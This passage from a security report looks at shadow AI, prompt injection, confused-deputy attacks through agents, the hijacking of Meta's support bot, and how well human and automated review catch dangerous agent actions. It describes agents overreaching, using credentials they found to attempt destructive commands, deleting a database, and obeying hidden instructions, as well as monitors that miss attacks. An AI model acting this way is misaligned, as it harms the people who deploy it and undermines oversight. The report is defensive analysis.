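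IBM's figures come closest to measuring harm, but they cover only organisations that had a breach, so the 43% is not the chance that an ordinary company will have a shadow AI incident. It is also unclear what the 43% is a share of. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents, while Canale and Soulis describe the previous year's 20% as a share of breached organisations. Emerging Europe points out that Ponemon studies different organisations each year, chooses them by judgement instead of at random, and estimates their costs without using financial records. IBM also sells the kind of security products that its findings support.

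Breaches involving shadow AI cost $400,000 more on average than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. Shadow AI may not have caused the difference, because large organisations have more staff who might use unapproved tools and more records to lose. About half of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, which suggests that many did limited damage.

Interviews also suggest that shadow AI is widespread and that little harm has come to light. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Interviewees at 26 of them described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that 80% or 90% of people used it. Even administrators with elevated access used unapproved tools. Interviewees reported no unapproved agents and no shadow AI in safety-critical work, and the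 researchers found no major incident. These are managers' impressions, and a manager may never hear of a leak through an account that the organisation can't see. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI credited early and thorough blocking, but its staff may have moved to their own devices.

### Why staff go around the rules

Most of these employees are trying to get their work done. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues trace shadow AI to pressure for productivity, gaps in what approved tools can do, and unclear guidance. An employee whose approved assistant can't open a large spreadsheet has an obvious reason to try one that can. But the interviewees said unapproved use continued after their organisations introduced official tools, so missing tools are only part of the explanation.

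Many employees have no clear rule to follow. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 40% of people in the Melbourne survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. IBM's study found that 35% of the breached organisations had no AI policy and another 33% were still developing one. In such a firm, an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot may break an old confidentiality rule without realising that it applies.

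People may hide even permitted AI use because they fear being judged. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. The fear has some basis, since earlier research found that people who disclose AI use can lose credibility and trust.

*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) describes another motive for hiding AI use, based on 19 interviews with people in fields such as law, IT and human resources. Interviewees learned from colleagues who shared what they knew about AI, but they saw removing the traces of AI from their work as a sign of professional expertise. The study excluded anyone whose employer explicitly prohibited AI, so fear of punishment for using a banned tool is unlikely to explain this. Nineteen interviews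 can't show how common the attitude is, and they took place in the winter of 2024–25, when fewer people used AI at work.

Secret chatbot use is a security problem partly because staff who hide it are less likely to report mistakes. Someone who has kept a chatbot secret from a manager for months will probably hesitate to admit pasting the wrong file into it. Without a report, the firm loses the chance to delete the conversation or change an exposed password before anyone else finds the data.

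### Asking for what the user may not do

An assistant often has more access than the person giving it instructions, so the user may be able to get it to do something that their own account would not allow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand), includes a hypothetical case of this.

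An organisation uses an agent to install software updates and gives it broad power to change files on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. These logs record which connections the firewall allowed or blocked, so an investigator would need them to trace a theft. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

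If the insider tried to delete the logs directly, the computer would check the insider's account and refuse. When the request goes through the agent, the computer checks the agent's account, which has permission to change the files. No software checks whether the insider may request the deletion. This is the confused deputy again, but the instruction comes from an authenticated user and contains no hidden text. A model trained to resist prompt injection would be unlikely to refuse, because the request sounds like housekeeping. Any remaining record may name only the agent. In a similar example about procurement, the agencies warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in the logs, which delays detection.

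The agencies recommend checking permission for each action, since an approval given when the agent started may no longer be valid. To stop this insider, the check has to cover the requester's rights as well as the agent's. The agencies also recommend running agents in isolated environments where they can't change logs. This would protect the logs even from an IT administrator with a grudge, who would pass a check on the requester's rights.

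Reports emerged at the start of June 2026 that attackers had used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had let the assistant help people recover their accounts. The attackers opened support chats, pretended to be owners who were locked out, and had the assistant link a new email address to each account. They could then reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions began to spread on the messaging service Telegram on May 31, and that attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

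Attackers had abused Meta's AI support bot for months before Meta released an emergency patch, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). Meta later told the state of Maine that attackers had probably hijacked 20,225 accounts, as Roth (2026) reported in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*.

Meta's system did make some checks, but they did not prove that the requester owned the Instagram account. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that the assistant relied on the requester's location, so attackers used a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Attackers also appear to have confirmed the new email address with a code, which would prove only that they could read the new mailbox.

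Meta blamed a bug, while Willison (2026) blamed the design, writing that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and that no support bot should be able to hand over an account in one step. Both explanations may be right, since a bug in one check does much less damage when there is a second check. Under the strict version of least privilege that David C cites, the assistant would have had only a stranger's privileges until the requester proved ownership. Until then, it could have explained how to recover an account but not changed the email address.

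In the firewall case, the organisation could have identified the requester, but nothing checked whether that person's access rights covered the request. In the Meta case, nothing verified that the requester owned the account. Neither failure depended on clever wording, and a better model would not reliably prevent either one.

Human help desks have a similar weakness. Verizon found that 6% of the outside attacks it studied began with pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, often by phone. If a firm's assistant can reset passwords or change bank details, software outside the model should block any change that the person asking could not make without the assistant, through the ordinary form or their own account, however convincing the request.

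This test does not stop people from misusing access that their jobs require. A sales manager about to join a competitor can ask an assistant to compile every customer's contacts and contract dates from records the manager is allowed to open, and may get in minutes what would once have taken days. Verizon suggests reviewing recent activity when someone with access to the most sensitive data resigns or loses their job, a simple step that caught many breaches in its data.

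### Telling mistakes, workarounds and malice apart

In a log, the sales manager's request may look just like preparation for a customer mailing. The firm needs to know what the person meant to do before it can decide how to respond. The employee may have made a mistake, either disclosing the data by accident or not realising that it was sensitive. They may have used a workaround, knowingly breaking a rule to get work done. Or they may have acted with malice, wanting to cause harm or make a private gain.

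Verizon's breach records show a similar distinction, though they cover all technology, not just AI. They include 1,750 breaches caused by errors and 766 caused by insiders who misused their access. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches and money in 33%. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. If those percentages hold for all 766 breaches, about 460 involved convenience and about 250 involved money. Malicious insiders try to avoid detection, so the records probably understate their share.

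The table applies the distinction to a customer list that an employee has put into an outside chatbot.

| | What happened | Signs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The employee attached the full list in place of a made-up sample | A single event, which the employee may report without being asked | Explain the error, and change the file label or default setting that made it easy |
| Workaround | The employee used a personal account because the approved tool rejected the file | Repeated use tied to current work, often by several colleagues | Provide a tool that can do the job, explain the rule, and then enforce it |
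| Malice | The employee copied the list to use it in a new job | Data unrelated to current work, unusual volume, deleted records or an approaching departure | Suspend access, preserve the evidence, and involve human resources and lawyers |

The firm should contain the leak before it determines the motive, because the list is equally exposed in all three cases. It should also be careful about treating secrecy as a sign of malice. If 61% of employees have avoided revealing their use of AI, hiding a chatbot from a manager is weak evidence of malice. Deleting logs is more suspicious, but even the request in the firewall case could come from a technician who wanted to free up disk space. An investigator could hardly tell whether the request was malicious if the only surviving record showed that an agent had deleted some files. The firm therefore needs a record of who made each request and how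 they worded it, stored where the agent cannot change it.

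## How reliably people catch dangerous actions

In several experiments in 2026, people stopped between 5% and 76% of the harmful actions that permission prompts showed them. They did worst when they were busy with other work and had already answered dozens of prompts. Organisations often count these prompts as a safeguard because they assume that a person who sees a dangerous action will refuse it.

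### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic reported the largest of these tests in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

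Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's review, which is done by a model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Review blocked it | Review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

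A firm that used both checks and stopped any command that failed either one would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, six more than with the review alone. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the review missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If the two checks had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the model missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too, which makes a person a poor backstop for this kind of review.

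People's catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the review's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many permission prompts, would produce this pattern. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random points. If it did not, the difference may be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked fastest from the start.

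The setting may have made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers were working on someone else's code and had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the review blocked in this experiment, and a review that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

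With over 1,000 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The rate in an ordinary office may differ from 13.6%, but the difference would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 points.

Automated review did worse in an earlier test. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while working for the company's own staff. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The review wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

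In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, the model might treat the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know best what they meant, so an attentive user could catch errors of this kind. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

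### Approval in daily use

Most of Claude Code's permission prompts concern harmless steps, and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Their settings are better evidence of how careful they are. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer runs directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those who had done so had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

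Users describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

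About 77% of survey respondents said they look more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges. Focusing on these requests is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it works only if the prompt makes the danger clear.

Approval prompts often don't give users enough information to recognise a dangerous action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the action, with some reports involving both. A typical prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets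 any code in the script run.

One user turned off an agent's protection against deleting files so it could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the files were recoverable, the user could not get them back. Public reports can't show how often agents do harm, and they make human approval look less reliable than it is, because a user who refuses a bad command has no accident to report.

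Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment but is much weaker evidence, because nobody assigned users to a mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

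### When people know that they are supervising

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting mail and arranging a trip. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The agent overreached on its own, without an attacker.

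Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model reviewed each action first, let eight through and referred ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

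| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Automated review, then approval | 44 | 10 | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 on average | 97 of 245 (40%) |

In the middle row, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who made every final decision. The row therefore doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach, and it can't be compared with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, where the review blocked commands by itself.

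The standing rules did worst largely because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted each time, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because the rules determined which actions each person saw.

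Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the original sample gives a similar result. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

Several differences help explain why people blocked 60% of overreach here but caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test:

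- Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had code to write.
- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. Nobody had to interpret a command.
- There were at most 18 prompts, too few to bring on the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50.
- Overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions, so participants had regular reasons to refuse. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session.
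- Before starting, Yan's participants answered questions about an assistant that buys, publishes, deletes or reads things without being asked. This was practically a rehearsal.

The two studies also asked people to judge different things. Anthropic's testers had to recognise that a command was dangerous, whereas Yan's participants only had to remember what they had asked for.

Even in these favourable conditions, 40% of the overreach got through. Among people who approved every action themselves, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Between 32% and 35% approved each of the other five actions. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may welcome a phone call they didn't request. It is harder to excuse participants in the standing-rules group, who approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts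 for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the individual invoice lines into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

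Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the proposed actions were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
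| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because only 20 people used each kind of prompt and the difference could be due to chance. When harmful actions depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether or not the prompt stated the consequence.

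More informative prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, a user who answered 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on the most informative kind, compared with 27 on the least. Few people would keep that up for long, especially if nearly every prompt was harmless. Half the proposals in the experiment were malicious, so Hossain and colleagues could not measure how quickly attention fades when malicious proposals are rare.

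### Watching an agent and checking its work

A user can watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 websites that each contained one manipulative design. Participants did half of the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the task and could pause it or reject its actions.

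Participants often did better when supervising an agent than when working alone. They avoided a harmful pre-selected setting 80% of the time when overseeing Operator and 33% when alone. For confusingly worded questions, the rates were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone already succeeded, and a decline in two. When a site pushed visitors to register unnecessarily, avoidance fell from 40% alone to 25% with oversight. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could move a rate by about nine points.

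Some of the gains came from Operator itself, which Tang and colleagues chose because it was the most robust of the six agents they had tested. Participants also avoided many traps by stopping whenever the agent did something unexpected, without knowing what was wrong. Their attention narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. One participant, explaining a purchase the agent had made, said, "I did not even see other ones".

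Spotting an agent that an attacker already controls is much harder. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use an agent for realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, without telling them that the study was about security. The agent was compromised in all nine scenarios. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75% had felt confident that they could recognise risks from AI. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. A firm therefore can't assume that its IT staff will notice what other employees miss.

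These participants got no prompt to make a decision. Like the purchasing manager who receives a slanted comparison of suppliers, they saw nothing on the screen that looked like a security question.

Checking finished work can also fail to catch problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

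In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds when adding up a member's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, but one with a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

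Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. That second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The tasks were short and the defects were planted, so the overall success rate won't apply to real software. But a manager should be wary of accepting an employee's confidence as proof that an agent's work is sound, and should ask what the employee tested.

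### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no in some circumstances. A plan appears once and describes the whole job, so the user can compare it directly with what they want. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one step, whose effect may depend on earlier steps that the user never saw, as with the auditor's report.

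The experiments also suggest that people are better at judging whether an outcome is what they asked for than whether a technical step is safe. Participants caught the most harm when Yan described actions in everyday terms and when Hossain and colleagues reminded them of their own restrictions.

However, the 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or want to add something, and Anthropic's experiment did not hide a dangerous step in a plan to see whether anyone noticed. Users also approve a plan before the agent has opened all the pages and files the job involves, any of which may contain an injection, so reviewing plans is more useful against misunderstandings and overreach than against attacks.

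### Automated review becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had fixed a different setting. It initially kept the mode optional for large organisations on its Enterprise plan to give their administrators time to review the change. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. The change therefore now affects many people who have never programmed.

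When auto mode's review blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic has a safety case for auto mode but also a commercial reason to prefer it, since agents can work longer without interruption. The company reports that auto mode users in business teams complete about 25% more code changes.

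The review still makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work. The review missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

Suppose agents at the hypothetical firm of 1,000 propose 100 clearly dangerous commands a year. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, staff approving every action would stop about 14 of them, automated review would stop about 89, and the two together would stop about 90. Limits on the agents' access would have to contain the other ten.

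In Yan's study, participants who saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them blocked no more overreach than those who judged all 18. This gives little support to the idea that automated review could make people more attentive by showing them fewer, more important prompts. But neither group saw enough prompts to become seriously tired of them, so the benefit might appear only over weeks of real work.

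Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A catch rate of 13.6% makes that advice hard to justify if the reviewer is a developer answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. It makes more sense if the reviewer has only a few decisions to make, knows what the change is meant to achieve and has time to check it.

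## Sorting actions into allowed, approved and blocked

An organisation can cut each employee's permission prompts from hundreds a day to a handful by deciding in advance which of an assistant's actions need a person's approval. It first removes access that the job does not require, because nobody has to review an action the assistant cannot carry out. It then sorts the remaining actions by the harm they could do, chooses a control for each, and designs the prompts for the few that still need approval.

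### Limiting access

Under the strict form of least privilege that David C cites, an assistant has no more power than whoever wrote the text it is reading. Suppose an accounts clerk asks an assistant to read a supplier's email. The supplier may submit an invoice and ask when the firm will pay it, but may not open the ledger or change the bank details on file. While the assistant is working with the supplier's text, it should not be able to open the ledger or change the bank details either, even though the clerk can. If the context holds text from several people, the assistant may do only what the least trusted of them may do.

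Applied literally, the rule would make an assistant almost useless after it reads its first outside email. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a less drastic principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The agent can still act if its design prevents the text from determining its actions. Three of the six designs they describe suit office work.

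In the plan-then-execute design, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside content. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Hidden text in a calendar entry can then change the wording of the email but can't add another action. The fixed plan is a minor limitation for an email assistant, because the choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a message says. It is a bigger one for jobs where each step depends on the result of the last. The plan also has to be narrow. If it lets an agent find and move any file, an attacker could still steer the agent into copying confidential files to a public network drive.

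The map-reduce design gives each outside document to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only in a fixed form, such as yes, no or a number. Other software then acts on the answers. If the model can report only whether a file is an invoice, the worst a malicious file can do is be counted as an invoice. But the assistant also loses any information that doesn't fit the form, such as a supplier's explanation of a short delivery.

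The dual LLM design can handle free text. One model reads the outside text and has no access to tools. A second model uses the tools without receiving the text, referring to it by a placeholder that ordinary software fills in at the end. This second model can't adapt its plan to the text's content, so the design is unsuitable for some jobs. The text can also still be unsafe, since an injection could make the reading model draft a reply with confidential data encoded in invisible characters.

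Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these drawbacks qualitatively, case by case. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a related system, CaMeL, gave provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. They found no product that offered its users anything similar.

A firm that buys its assistant can still get part of the benefit. It can give one assistant access to outside mail and another access to the ledger, and use read-only logins wherever the job allows. It can also run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the files and network connections the job needs. Willison (2026) agrees with a fellow security writer that a sandbox is the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker.

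An assistant that has been told never to delete anything can still do so if its access allows it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules for coding agents with a gate, a piece of software that blocks forbidden requests. The agents seldom tried anything forbidden, and with a neutral rules file and no gate, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. But one agent running with the gate tried a destructive command seven times, using every credential it had found, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked every attempt. Without it, whether the command ran would have depended on the agent's own restraint, and the agent was already trying other people's credentials.

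### Sorting what remains

For each action the assistant can still take, the organisation needs to know whether the action can be undone, whether it reaches anyone outside, and how sensitive the data is. The answers depend on the target as well as the tool. Anthropic points out that sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak. In one case at the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. "Send an email" is therefore too broad a category, because replying to the address on a supplier's record is a different action from writing to an address found in an attachment.

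Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the firm's own systems. The software practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied distinguished deleting a file they could easily restore from making a system change they could not reverse. Someone also has to notice a mistake in time to reverse it. A clerk has weeks to correct a draft ledger entry but may have only hours to recall a payment.

Messages to colleagues are riskier than they look. Keeping them inside the firm prevents a direct leak, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use them to ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The request would appear under a name the colleague recognizes.

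People also tend to underrate the risk of read access. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, yet 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data. A request to read the payroll file is both read-only and a request for sensitive data. Reading the file doesn't change it, but it puts the contents in the assistant's context, and an injected instruction may then make the assistant send them elsewhere. An assistant that has read the payroll file should lose the ability to write to outsiders for the rest of that session.

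An action can run without approval if the firm can easily undo it, it stays inside the firm, and it involves nothing sensitive. If one of these conditions isn't met, the action needs a check, which the firm can assign to automated review or to the user. If the firm can't undo the action and it also reaches outside the firm, a second person should approve it or the firm should block it.

Some actions should be blocked regardless of how the questions are answered, because they would weaken every other control. The main ones are deleting logs, changing the assistant's own permissions and granting access to others. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows why access grants need a fixed block, because hidden text on a page led browser agents to approve access that was not mentioned in their task. A gate that had information on which access each task required let through all 73 legitimate runs.

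### Choosing a control

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026 and found three common ways for people to control them. Many products combine these methods.

| Control | Products | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, tools or networks | 16 | Users can usually widen them during a session but not narrow them |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 15 | Users tire, and each "always allow" removes a future check |
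| Written policy | 14 | A rule in ordinary language may depend on the model to obey it |

Only two of the products offered any way to tighten limits again. Wang and colleagues link loose limits to a July 2025 accident in which the coding agent Replit deleted a live database during development work because its settings gave it write access to live systems. They also warn that the most reliable controls are the hardest for ordinary employees to use. Employees can write rules in plain English, but such rules often work only if the model follows them. Rules that software enforces usually require a developer or an administrator. Asking a model to translate policy into enforceable rules only partly solves the problem, because one such system missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

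A fixed rule is best where software can check a condition without judgement, such as whether a recipient is on the supplier list or an amount is under a limit. The result stays consistent however many requests there are. Automated review suits frequent actions that need some judgement, if the firm can repair occasional errors. Users should decide questions about what they want, provided there are few such questions.

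Requiring a second person's approval is worth the delay where one deceived or dishonest employee could do serious damage. The second approver needs a separate source of information, such as a phone call to a number already on file, because two people looking at the same misleading screen are likely to make the same mistake.

The firm should test a product's settings before relying on them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. The researchers set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers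 found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, which could open Gmail without the approval that ordinary chat required.

These products change quickly, so those faults may be gone, but a firm can easily repeat the test by selecting each setting, asking for an action it should stop, and checking whether the action is stopped. The firm should also try to withdraw a permission after granting it. Michael and Roesner found that old sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to folders and that the app had no setting to revoke it.

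### Whether people are indispensable

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't replace people in these decisions, and give five reasons:

- A reviewing model compares actions with the user's request, and requests are often vague.
- Some of the facts that matter are not in any text the model can read, so a better model would not help.
- An attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that reviews it.
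- A person who sets a rule expresses an intention directly, and nobody has to infer it.
- None of the 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

The point about products is now out of date. By November 12, automated review was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The point was weak even in April, since a supplier may choose permission prompts because they are easy to build or because they shift blame to the user.

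Fixed limits express intentions directly, and software can check a rule such as "read only this folder" the same way every time. Approvals do this less well, because a user who agrees to nearly every prompt is hardly making a considered choice with each click. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people also caught far fewer of them than the review did.

Deception is a more serious problem, and Anthropic has designed its review to reduce it. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, or the agent's explanations, so hidden text in a supplier's email can't reach it directly. Anthropic also found that including this material made the review worse at catching overreach.

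The design leaves at least two gaps. Pasted text still counts as the user's own message, so the reviewing model may mistake an attacker's words for the user's. The model also can't see what the agent has read, so it often can't tell where a detail came from, a limitation Anthropic accepts. In an accounts department, a bank account number copied from a fraudulent invoice would look the same to the model as one from the supplier's record.

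Automated review has done badly in some tests. Willison describes runs in which it let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the review missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the agent's authority. The account is second-hand and undated, and the test used an older model, so it is a poor guide to today's rate. Still, the 89% in Anthropic's experiment applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and actions that are dangerous only because nobody authorised them are harder for a model to recognise.

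Attackers can deceive both people and models, so the choice of which should decide is better based on what each can know. A reviewing model doesn't tire, but only the user knows whether "clean up the old files" covers last year's contracts. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had consented to.

Missing information is therefore the best of the five reasons for keeping people involved, but it does not justify asking them to approve every step. Wang and colleagues would also let models filter routine cases and keep people as the final authority. They cite a research system that asked the user only about risky actions. In controlled tests, it prevented every targeted attack with a 2% loss in usefulness. No product they surveyed had adopted it.

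### What the prompt should show

A user deciding whether to approve an action needs to know what it will do, who will receive the result and where the request came from. Most prompts show much less. Wang and colleagues found that everyday prompts often show only a command, while the fullest displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, usually come with the rarer kinds of approval.

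Hossain and colleagues based their experimental prompt, which had the lowest rate of harmful approvals in their study, on four principles. The prompt repeats the user's original restriction word for word. It names the exact file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own description. It states the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps in one place. It links each claim to the evidence and shows any gap in that evidence.

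An approval prompt for a change to a supplier's bank details might read: "This will send all future payments to a new account. The account number comes from an email received today. The sender's address does not match the supplier's record. You asked only for a summary of new mail." The clerk doesn't have to understand a command or remember what they asked for that morning.

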